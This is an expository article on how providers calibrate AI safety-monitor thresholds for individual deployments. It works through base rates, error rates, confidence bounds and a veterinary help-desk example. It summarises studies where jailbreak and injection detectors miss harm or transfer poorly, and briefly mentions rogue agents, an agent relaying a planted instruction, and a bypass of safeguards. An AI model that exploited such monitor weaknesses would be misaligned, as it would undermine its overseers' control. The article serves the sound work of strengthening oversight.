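# When local evidence should override a global safety calibration

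## What a monitor's calibration is and what making it local means

A safety monitor is a classifier or model that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for possible harm. When a score reaches a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm or blocks the case. The system's provider usually fits that threshold once, on evidence pooled from all its deployments (the customers, products or domains in which the system runs), and applies it to every customer. This pooled threshold is the global calibration. A local calibration is a threshold set for one deployment, partly or wholly from its own data.

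One threshold rarely suits every deployment equally well, since pharmacists and network administrators routinely write things that look alarming out of context. But a single deployment seldom has much evidence of its own, especially about the rare harmful cases the monitor exists to catch. Statisticians faced the same problem long before AI, for instance when they had to estimate a county's poverty rate from a national survey that had reached only a few people there. The main methods they use for this, which is called small area estimation, are hierarchical models and empirical Bayes. These combine a unit's own limited data with evidence from many similar units. They also help decide when a deployment's own evidence is strong enough to override the provider's default.

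### From a case to an alarm

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor with nearly the simplest possible design. As a language model writes, a second model estimates the probability that the text so far is safe. In one experiment the second model is Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the probability falls below a single fixed threshold. The provider decides separately whether to halt the output, call a stronger checker or send the conversation to a human reviewer. If the score measures harm instead of safety, the monitor flags every case at or above the threshold. Raising the threshold then loosens the monitor, so that it flags fewer cases, and lowering it tightens the monitor.

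The score can also come from the model being monitored. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, assesses each conversation right after responding. The assessment includes the kind of harm involved and a priority score for human review. Whether the score comes from the model itself or a separate one, it is only an approximate signal of whether a case is harmful, and someone still has to decide what score is too high.

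### Two senses of calibration

Engineers use the word "calibration" for two different properties, and a monitor can have one without the other.

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match true probabilities, so that about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are in fact harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between the stated confidence and the share that turned out right. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its monitor, LLaDA-Guard, and 0.1384 for a rival, Qwen3Guard. But Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones, which shows that a monitor can rank cases better and still be less well calibrated.

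A calibrated threshold is one that meets a target error rate. Schirmer and colleagues show how to fit one. The provider picks a tolerated rate of false alarms, ε, and collects n labelled harmless examples. It then takes the most eager threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × (observed false-alarm rate) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The added 1/(n + 1) is a penalty for small samples. The resulting guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples the provider might have drawn. A stricter version holds for all but a small chosen fraction of those samples, but it requires a more conservative threshold and usually more data.

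Only the order of the scores matters for deciding which cases to flag. If an engineer squares both the threshold and the scores, which lie between 0 and 1, the monitor flags the same cases as before, but its scores no longer represent the same probabilities.

Both properties depend on where the calibration data came from. The guarantee of Schirmer and colleagues assumes that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the traffic the monitor will see. A threshold fitted on pooled traffic is therefore guaranteed only for the pool as a whole, not for any particular deployment in it. The rate could be 1% overall but 0.2% at one customer and 4% at another. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports how calibration varied across domains for a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. The detector's ECE was 0.023 within the domain that supplied its calibration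 data and 0.156 across domains. A threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% in the others, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile.

Another weakness of calibrated scores is that they depend on how common harm is. Lek and colleagues convert their raw score into a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless cases are equally common. A message that fits both descriptions equally well therefore scores 0.5. In a deployment where one case in a thousand is harmful, the true probability that this message is harmful is 0.1%.

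### Error rates and the base rate

Three quantities describe how a threshold performs in a deployment:

- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.
- The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor does not flag.
- The *base rate* is the share of all cases in the deployment that are harmful.

Lowering one of the two error rates tends to raise the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. Its fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, had a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first stage flags, lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

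Neither rate gives what a reviewer most wants to know when an alarm comes in, which is the chance that it is right. That chance is the monitor's precision, and it also depends on the base rate. Write π for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule then gives

precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20%, and checks 100,000 cases in each of four deployments.

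| Base rate | Harmful cases | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, while precision falls from nine in ten to less than one in a hundred. The threshold meets its 1% target in every row, and in that sense is equally well calibrated throughout. So a customer who complains that nearly all of its alarms are false may just have very little harm in its traffic. The provider has to check the false-positive rate to find out whether the default threshold fits that customer.

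*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates how good a tool for predicting violent re-arrest must be for half its alarms to be right. At a base rate of 1%, the tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one. The monitor in the table is only 80 times as likely to do so, so its precision at that base rate is below half.

Published precision figures therefore don't carry over well to settings with a different base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for spotting AI agents that go rogue, reports a precision of 60% "at realistic base rates" for its best monitor. That monitor catches 95.4% of rogue runs and has a false-positive rate of 5.6%, and the 60% figure assumes the test set's own base rate of 8.1%. If one run in a thousand were rogue, the same monitor's precision would be under 2%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) pairs each unethical sequence of actions with an ethical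 one, so its base rate is 50%. Its results include F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of unethical sequences caught. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scores 0.667 in all five domains, exactly what a monitor that flagged everything would score.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out that a monitor can miss much of the risk and still have high accuracy because it classifies many harmless records correctly. For example, if 0.1% of records are harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

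*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a paper on predicting robot failures, derives a lower bound on precision by putting the worst guaranteed error rates into Bayes' rule. Precision rises with the base rate, so a provider that does not know a deployment's exact base rate can still compute this bound from a lower bound on the base rate.

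### The choice for a new deployment

When a customer joins, the provider can keep the default setting, fit one to the customer's own data, or blend the two. The default draws on the most evidence, including nearly all the harmful cases the provider has seen, but ignores how the new customer differs from others. A locally fitted setting reflects those differences but may also fit the noise in a small sample. Blending, which statisticians call shrinkage, moves the local setting part of the way towards the default, and further when the local data are weaker.

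Many providers deliberately use a single setting. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, applies one global threshold to every dataset and caps the false-positive rate at 1%. The stated reason for this cap is that, according to operators, users tire of the alerts above roughly that rate and start to ignore the detector or work around it.

False alarms block legitimate work, and even a low rate can be a problem. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier system for blocking harmful requests refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which together limited its practical use. A provider may knowingly accept false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, as a safety margin. It made this margin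 much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After outside researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The model's filters could misfire even on very simple questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how the writer asked "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model.

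The harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. In the coding monitor described above, a blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. Anthropic uses the same logic in a two-stage filter for conversations. The first stage can have more false positives because it passes flagged exchanges to a better classifier instead of refusing them.

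When a monitor misses harm, the victims are often people outside the deployment. Zhang and colleagues cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which attackers, probably backed by a state, used Claude Code to try to break into the systems of about thirty organisations. A provider that waits for feedback will also hear mostly about false alarms, because customers complain when the monitor blocks their work, but nobody reports a harmful conversation that went unnoticed.

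### Why loosening and tightening need different evidence

Changing the threshold affects only the cases whose scores lie between the old setting and the new one. If the provider loosens the threshold, the monitor stops flagging those cases, so the false-positive rate can't rise and the miss rate can't fall. The provider needs harmful examples to find out how many harmful cases score in that range. If the provider tightens the threshold, the monitor starts flagging the cases in the range, so the miss rate can't rise, but the change may interrupt harmless work. The provider can measure how much using harmless examples, and any busy deployment produces thousands of them.

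Harmless conversations alone cannot justify loosening the threshold, however many there are. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that a threshold fitted only on independent safe examples keeps the false-positive rate near its target with high probability, but notes that this control does not by itself bound the share of unsafe cases missed. A customer can therefore show conclusively that the default blocks too much of its ordinary work without showing what a looser setting would let through.

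Even a large developer monitoring its own staff has far fewer examples of dangerous actions than of ordinary ones. Anthropic measured the coding monitor's false-positive rate on 10,000 real actions but its miss rate on only 52 real dangerous ones, because an agent had to attempt each one in a live session and someone had to capture and label it. The 17% miss rate therefore rests on about nine missed actions. The 52 also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Zhang and colleagues dealt with the shortage by using a stronger classifier as the reference. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages do not account for harm that both missed.

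Tightening a monitor still needs some justification, because constant interruptions train people to approve requests without scrutiny. Before Anthropic introduced the coding monitor, Claude Code asked users to approve commands one by one, and they accepted 93% of the requests. But loosening needs stronger justification than tightening, and some providers already build a version of this difference into their products. Microsoft lets every Azure OpenAI customer set its own severity thresholds but requires approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

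### The veterinary help desk

In a hypothetical example, a provider uses one default alarm threshold for 200 deployments, with a false-positive rate of 1% across the pool. A veterinary help desk then joins, and its staff and clients ask about drug doses all day. Ordinary questions, such as how much of a painkiller a small cat can take or how far apart to space two sedatives, trigger alarms.

The monitor has some reason to react to questions about drug doses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives a question about the right dose of a drug as its example of a request that is meant harmlessly but carries a high risk of unintended harm. Someone who wanted to hurt an animal or a person could also word a question much as a worried pet owner would.

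The provider reviews the help desk's traffic and finds that the monitor flags 12 of 400 harmless conversations at the default threshold. The customer asks for a looser threshold. The provider knows of only five harmful conversations from this deployment, and the monitor catches all five at both thresholds.

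## Checking whether the global threshold holds in a new deployment

In the veterinary example, the monitor flagged 12 of 400 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 3% against a target of 1%. That is a reason to investigate, but the provider doesn't yet know what is wrong or whether a new threshold would fix it. It has to measure the default threshold properly on local traffic and then work out why it fits badly.

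### Running the default unchanged

The provider runs the monitor on the customer's traffic at the default threshold and stores every score, including those that raise no alarm. Reviewers label a random sample of the scored cases. The provider then compares the share of harmless cases that were flagged to the target, and also checks the miss rate if the sample contains enough harmful cases. The provider should leave the monitor unchanged during the check, because a measured error rate applies only to the scorer and threshold that produced it.

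Getting a random sample takes some care. In *ConformalGuard*, a study of email filters, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) warn that emails confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample of legitimate email. Some were cleared automatically by the filter, and others come from analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations. Cases that the monitor cleared are the most misleading, since none of them can be a false alarm.

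The provider should also count alarms directly. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found that the public code for the DonkeyRail detector estimated error rates by interpolating between points on a curve. For one version of the detector, the code gave a false-positive rate of 50%, but that version had flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%. Direct counting changed at least one error rate for each of the 21 versions.

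When harm is rare, the provider can estimate the false-positive rate quite well before anyone labels anything. Write A for the alarm rate, the share of all local cases that the monitor flags. With π, m and f again standing for the base rate, miss rate and false-positive rate,

A = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f.

The miss rate must lie between 0 and 1, so

(A − π)/(1 − π) ≤ f ≤ A/(1 − π).

Suppose the monitor flags 3% of a deployment's traffic and at most one case in a thousand is harmful. The false-positive rate is then between 2.9% and 3.0%. For this estimate, the provider needs only an upper limit on the base rate, which must come from labels or from knowledge of the customer.

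The miss rate is hard to measure when harmful conversations are rare. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful and the monitor misses 20% of those, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 unflagged conversations to find one miss.

### Three causes of misfit

A default threshold can seem wrong for a new deployment because harm is more or less common there, because harmless traffic gets different scores, or because "harmful" means something different.

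A change in the base rate alone affects the monitor's precision but not its error rates. The default threshold therefore still meets its target, though a provider that weighs the total damage from misses against that from false alarms may want a different one. The base rate also has a limited effect on the number of alarms. If harmful traffic rises from 0.1% to 0.5% of the total, the alarm rate can rise by at most 0.4 percentage points. If the monitor flags 3% of a customer's traffic but only 1% of the pool's, the base rate can explain the whole difference only if at least 2% of the customer's traffic is harmful. Reviewers can check this by labelling a sample of the alarms.

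If harmless traffic scores higher than in the pool, the false-positive rate rises. This is the most likely explanation at the help desk, where ordinary questions about doses resemble dangerous ones. Because nearly all the traffic is harmless, the provider can see most of this change without labels by comparing the local and pooled score distributions, especially around the threshold. Harmful cases may score differently too, but they are too few to visibly change the distribution, so the provider needs labelled harmful examples to detect that difference.

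Finally, the customer and the provider may disagree about what counts as harmful. A question about how much of a sedative would kill a large dog might be alarming in a general chatbot but routine in a veterinary practice that puts animals down. If the same words are acceptable in one setting but not in another, changing the threshold can't resolve the disagreement, because identical inputs get identical scores. Xiao illustrates the problem with 64 pairs of cases in which the task, the source text and the reply were identical, but a policy outside the text allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A detector given only the text was right in 64 of the 128 cases, while one that also had access to the policy was right in all 128.

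Unlabelled traffic can't show whether the customer and the provider disagree about what the monitor should flag. Labels can show this only if the reviewers apply the customer's policy, so a vet and the provider's staff should both review the same sample of the help desk's conversations. If they disagree about many of them, the monitor probably needs the customer's policy as an extra input.

### How thresholds transfer to new harmless traffic

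Several recent experiments fitted a threshold on one collection of harmless text and tested it on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model ignore its safety training. Four of the detectors use signals inside the model, and a fifth uses only the prompt's wording. For each of four openly available chat models, the researchers set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot.

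| Detector | What it examines | False-positive rate on ToxicChat across the four models (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | Internal representations, compared with those of harmless and malicious examples | 11.6–27.2% |
| Supervised probe | Internal representations, through a classifier trained on labelled examples | 12.4–19.8% |
| GradSafe | The changes a prompt would make to the model in training, compared with those of safe and unsafe prompts | 7.8–30.4% |
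| HiddenDetect | Internal signals related to refusing a request | 2.6–9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | How improbable the wording is | 12.2–17.4% |

On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the target. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push a rate up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. This seems to be mainly because real users' harmless prompts score higher than curated ones. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks don't explain the result. The gap may be unusually wide for MTK and the supervised probe because both also used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text when computing their scores.

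When Tehabsim and colleagues refitted MTK's threshold on other ToxicChat prompts, its false-positive rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. These results partly support improving the global default. A provider that had calibrated on curated prompts could remove much of the error for all its customers by recalibrating on real traffic, before making any local exceptions.

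The email results in *ConformalGuard* were milder. The method applies the same small-sample penalty as Schirmer and colleagues, in a different form, and its target false-alarm rate was 1%. One scorer was BERT, a small language model the researchers had trained to recognise phishing and spam. With a threshold set using legitimate emails from the Enron collection, it flagged 2.1% of 801 legitimate emails from another collection, SpamAssassin. With a threshold set using SpamAssassin emails, it flagged 1.1% of the same 801, so changing the source added only about eight false alarms.

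The other two scorers were older general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o flagged 0.1% of the Enron emails with a threshold set on Enron and 1.7% with one set on SpamAssassin. It gave only ten distinct scores, so its threshold could move only in large jumps, which may explain much of the difference. GPT-4o stayed under the target when the Enron threshold was applied to SpamAssassin, and Claude stayed under it in both directions.

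Bista and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much the false-positive rate can rise on a new source. If the method guarantees a rate of at most α on the calibration source, the rate on the new source is at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the two sources' harmless cases. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two sources give to any one event. In practice the limit can be too loose to help. A simple text classifier could tell which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, which suggests that ε was large, yet the false-positive rates rose by less than two percentage points. The default threshold can therefore still work tolerably well when a customer's vocabulary looks very different from the pool's, so comparing the scores is more informative than comparing the text.

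Xiao's experiment produced a much larger failure. DonkeyRail is meant to catch replies in which one AI agent passes a planted instruction to another. It scores how closely a reply's wording matches the emails the agent has read, so it also tends to flag harmless replies that quote those emails. Xiao collected harmless replies from two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with 192 from each for calibration and 192 for testing. In some, the user had asked for a quotation or a reused template. The calibration and test sets differed in how the requests were worded and how the source emails were formatted.

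The fitted thresholds raised no alarms on the calibration replies from either model. On the test replies, they flagged 15 of 192 from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%). In an earlier run, where calibration and test replies shared the same request templates, the fitted threshold raised no false alarms on the test set. New wording, new formats or both could have caused the alarms on the test replies, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The 192 calibration replies also came from only 24 request templates, so they were less informative than their number suggests.

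Raising the detector's threshold from its default to the fitted value also made it miss more harmful replies. Of the 19 Luna replies that passed on the planted instruction, it caught 11 at the default threshold and one at the fitted threshold. The change in templates did not cause this loss. Sol produced no harmful replies, so the detector's miss rate on Sol is unknown.

All these experiments calibrated on one narrow source at a time. A provider's global calibration uses data from many deployments, which will probably resemble a new customer's traffic more closely than Dolly resembles ToxicChat. The size of the errors in these experiments therefore doesn't reliably show how badly a default threshold based on well-pooled data would fit.

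### Misses that a false-positive check overlooks

A default threshold can also meet its false-positive target while missing most of the harm. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a self-harm detector trained on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. They tested it on other posts from the same forums, then on 20,000 texts from internal logs of language model use.

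| | Forum posts | Internal logs |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | about 50% | 0.4% |
| False-positive rate | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 4% | 64% |
| Precision | 98% | 30% |

The published rates imply that the detector caught 32 of the 89 harmful texts in the logs and raised 74 false alarms. Zhang and Ren describe the detector as almost unusable in practice because of false refusals. But its false-positive rate was lower on the logs than on the forum posts. If both error rates had stayed the same, the lower base rate alone would have cut precision from 98% to about 20%. The more serious problem was the 57 harmful texts the detector missed, and loosening the threshold to reduce false alarms could only have increased that number.

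Changes in wording may be one reason for the misses. In a further experiment, Zhang and Ren had a language model reword the forum posts and ran the detector again. The false-positive rate rose only from 1.8% to 1.9%, but the miss rate rose from 4% to 30%. A provider that tested the detector only on harmless text would not have seen the increase in misses. The rewording also shortened some posts, so lost content may explain part of that increase.

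The definition of harm also changed between the two tests. A forum post counted as harmful if it came from the suicide forum, whereas a logged text counted as harmful if all five annotators agreed it was. Some of the 64% may therefore reflect the change in definition. The annotators' rule also excluded every text on which they disagreed. Those are likely to be the hardest cases, so the detector may do even worse on the full logs.

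Even a miss rate measured on real harmful cases can mislead if it averages over very different groups. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing a model's design and performance, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The overall results were good. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones.

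The model card also breaks detection down by racial group. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the consequences depend on whether the test images are representative, and that US racial categories don't measure how people look. Other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs do better.

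An average can hide a gap of this size. Suppose a monitor catches 61% of harmful cases in one group and 88% in all others. If the first group makes up a tenth of the harmful cases in the pool, overall detection is 85%. At a customer where that group makes up 60% of the harmful cases, the same monitor at the same threshold catches only 72%. The provider should therefore break down its pooled results by language, topic and type of user wherever it has enough harmful examples, and compare the customer with the results for the groups it serves.

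### Whether a small local fit would do better

These studies show that a default threshold can fail to transfer, but not that one fitted on a small local sample would be better overall. The most direct evidence for a local fit comes from Tehabsim and colleagues, who also calibrated MTK on samples of ToxicChat no larger than the Dolly sample. The false-positive rate on ToxicChat was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the data mattered more than its quantity, though this comparison covers only false positives.

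In Xiao's experiment, the threshold that failed had been fitted to a small local sample. Compared with the detector's default, it cut false alarms on Luna's test replies from 70 to 15, but detections fell from 11 to one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does. The 19 harmful replies are too few to measure the drop in detections precisely, and the veterinary help desk has only five.

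## How many local examples are needed

The monitor caught all five of the help desk's known harmful conversations, so its observed miss rate there is zero. But a monitor that misses a third of harmful conversations would still catch five in a row about one time in eight. The provider needs to know how high the true miss rate could be, given so few cases.

### What a clean record proves

If the true miss rate is p and the harmful cases are independent, the monitor catches all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians take as an upper bound the value of p at which this probability falls to a small chosen level δ:

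p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With δ = 5%, this is a 95% confidence bound, meaning that the method sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time. For the help desk's five cases, the bound is 45%. Even though the monitor missed none of the five, we can't rule out at that confidence level that it misses nearly half the harm there.

If a sample of n cases contains no misses and n is more than about 30, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A hundred cases with no misses give a bound of about 3%.

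When the monitor has missed some cases, the provider can use the Clopper-Pearson bound. For x misses among n cases, it is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = δ, summing from j = 0 to x,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The left side is the probability of x misses or fewer, and with x = 0 the equation reduces to the formula for a clean record. Solving it for n gives the number of harmful cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than a chosen limit.

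| Limit on the miss rate | Cases needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The provider should choose a column before it starts. If it plans for 59 cases but extends the sample to 93 after finding one miss, a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

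Applying the same method at both ends, with 2.5% on each side, gives a 95% interval. Anthropic's coding monitor missed about nine of 52 real dangerous actions, which gives an interval of 8% to 30% for its miss rate. The help desk had 12 false alarms in 400 harmless conversations, which gives an interval of 1.6% to 5.2% for its false alarm rate. That whole interval is above the 1% target, so 400 harmless conversations are enough to show that the default does not fit the help desk, as long as the conversations are independent.

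Some common methods for estimating uncertainty fail when the monitor has made no errors. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, warn that the usual interval based on the normal distribution is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. If the monitor catches five attacks out of five, the interval has zero width. Bootstrapping, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data, has the same flaw. Every resample of five caught attacks contains only caught attacks, so the reported range for the detection rate would be 100% to 100%. 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a vendor's guide to setting the threshold of a jailbreak filter, recommends bootstrapping for measuring uncertainty.

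### Finding enough harmful cases

If one conversation in 2,000 is harmful, reviewers must label about 118,000 conversations to find 59 harmful ones. At a minute each, that is roughly a year of full-time work for one person. The same labelling yields nearly 118,000 harmless examples, far more than the provider needs. Labelling only the flagged conversations would be quicker but would not find any harmful conversations that went unflagged.

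0DIN tells customers to label a few hundred prompts from their own traffic, but also says they need at least 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts for numbers they can "loosely trust". At 0DIN's example attack rate of 1%, 300 prompts would contain about three attacks, and a customer would have to label about 10,000 prompts to find 100.

Even 59 harmful cases are enough only if the monitor is nearly perfect. A monitor with a true miss rate of 2% would miss at least one of the 59 about 70% of the time and so fail a test that allows no misses. If the miss rate is 20%, no sample can honestly show that it is below 5%, and the provider can only estimate it. Whittle and colleagues give the total number of cases this takes as

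N = s(1 − s) / (SE² × π),

where s is the expected detection rate, π is the base rate and SE is the standard error the evaluator will accept. To estimate an 80% detection rate to within five percentage points either way, the provider needs about 246 harmful cases. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, that means labelling about 492,000 conversations.

A provider considering only a looser threshold needs to know only what share of harmful cases score between the default and the looser setting. If none of 59 harmful cases falls in that range, the provider can be 95% confident that loosening adds at most five percentage points to the miss rate, whatever that rate was before. Harmful cases in that range already raise alarms under the default, so reviewers can find them by checking only the alarms. With a false-positive rate of 3%, 118,000 conversations produce about 3,600 alarms.

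This reduces the labelling but not the wait, because the harmful conversations still have to occur. A deployment with 200 conversations a day takes more than a year and a half to reach 118,000. None of the help desk's five known cases falls between the two thresholds, but with so few cases, the looser setting could still raise the miss rate by as much as 45 percentage points.

### Red-team and synthetic cases

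A provider can get harmful examples faster by paying a red team to try to get harmful requests past the monitor, or by having a language model write the requests. Either could produce 59 cases in a day. The bound then applies to the kind of attack the testers or the model wrote. To apply it to the deployment, the provider has to assume that the monitor catches real harm there at least as often as it catches these attacks.

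That assumption is hard to check with few real cases, and there are reasons to doubt it. Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector missed far more posts after a rewording. 0DIN warns that a threshold tuned on public collections of hand-crafted jailbreaks won't transfer to a customer's traffic. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* argues that labelled unsafe examples rarely cover everything that appears in deployment, partly because attackers adapt.

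The same paper also shows that a few examples can work well when they do match. Its detectors learn what safe text looks like and often flag unfamiliar but harmless text. After the researchers adjusted the scores using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, the false-positive rate fell from 12–92%, depending on the model, to at most 4.1%. But the test attacks came from the same collections as the attacks used for the adjustment, and a provider facing new attackers doesn't have that advantage.

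The provider can account for doubts about how much of the harm the red team's attacks represent. Suppose it believes they represent 80% of the harm in a deployment, and the monitor catches all 59 of them. The miss rate on that 80% is at most 5%, but on the other 20% it could be as high as 100%. The overall bound is therefore 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%. More red-team cases of the same kind cannot bring it below 20%.

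Red-team cases are more conclusive when the monitor fails than when it succeeds. If a looser threshold lets through a realistic request for a lethal dose, that one example is important evidence that the threshold can miss dangerous requests.

### Setting a threshold from harmless cases

So far the threshold has been fixed in advance. If the provider uses local data to choose a new one, it needs a margin for chance. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested the obvious method of picking the threshold whose observed error rate just meets the target. Across 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each, about half of the chosen thresholds had error rates above the target on the full population.

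Their alternative is an order-statistic rule, so called because it uses the rank order of the scores. The provider scores n harmless cases that it did not use to build the monitor and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It then takes the kth score as the threshold and flags everything above it. Let α be the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The threshold violates this limit only if at least k of the n scores fall below the level that separates the top α of all harmless traffic from the rest. Each score falls below that level with probability 1 − α, so the probability of a violation is at most

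v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summing from j = k to n.

The provider picks the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ. If even the highest score doesn't qualify, the sample is too small. The minimum is n = log δ / log(1 − α), the same formula as for a clean record, so at 95% confidence a 5% limit requires 59 harmless cases and a 1% limit requires 299. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that this minimum applies only to the cases held out to set the threshold, not to the training cases. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses the rule, with α and δ both set to 10% by default, which requires only 22 cases.

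The margin is large in small samples. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the rule allows no alarms among the help desk's 400 harmless conversations, so the highest score becomes the threshold. It allows four alarms among 1,000 conversations and 83 among 10,000. A provider with little data therefore has to raise the threshold further to be confident of meeting its false-positive target, and may miss more harm.

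The formula from Schirmer and colleagues needs just 99 harmless cases for a 1% target, because its guarantee holds only on average. With exactly 99 cases, the threshold it picks has up to a 37% chance of flagging more than 1% of harmless cases.

A more general result, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, needs far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* uses it to show that a threshold set to flag a share q of m harmless calibration cases has a true false-positive rate of at most

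q + √(log(2/δ) / (2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, the second term alone falls to 5% only at 738 cases and to 1% only at 18,445. In return, the inequality covers every possible threshold at once, so the provider can compare many settings on the same sample without weakening the guarantee.

The order-statistic rule can also limit misses if the provider applies it to harmful cases. Tong and colleagues did something similar with forecasts of mass killings by states, using 6,365 records, only 60 of which preceded a killing. They suggested limiting missed killings to 20%, with 90% confidence, for users who could accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other records.

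### Conversations that are not independent

All these formulas assume independent cases, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Real traffic comes in clusters. One vet may ask about the same sedative twenty times, and if the monitor flags the question once, it will probably flag it again.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. Suppose each user contributes m conversations, and the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations by the same user is ρ. The variance of the estimated rate is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent conversations. This factor is the design effect, and dividing the number of conversations by it gives the effective sample size.

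For 600 conversations from 30 users, m is 20. If ρ = 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the 600 conversations provide only as much information as 125 independent ones. With no errors in the sample, the 95% bound is then about 2.4%, rather than the 0.5% that 600 independent conversations would give. Collecting more conversations from the same 30 users soon stops helping, because they can never provide more information than 150 independent conversations would. The provider should look for more users instead.

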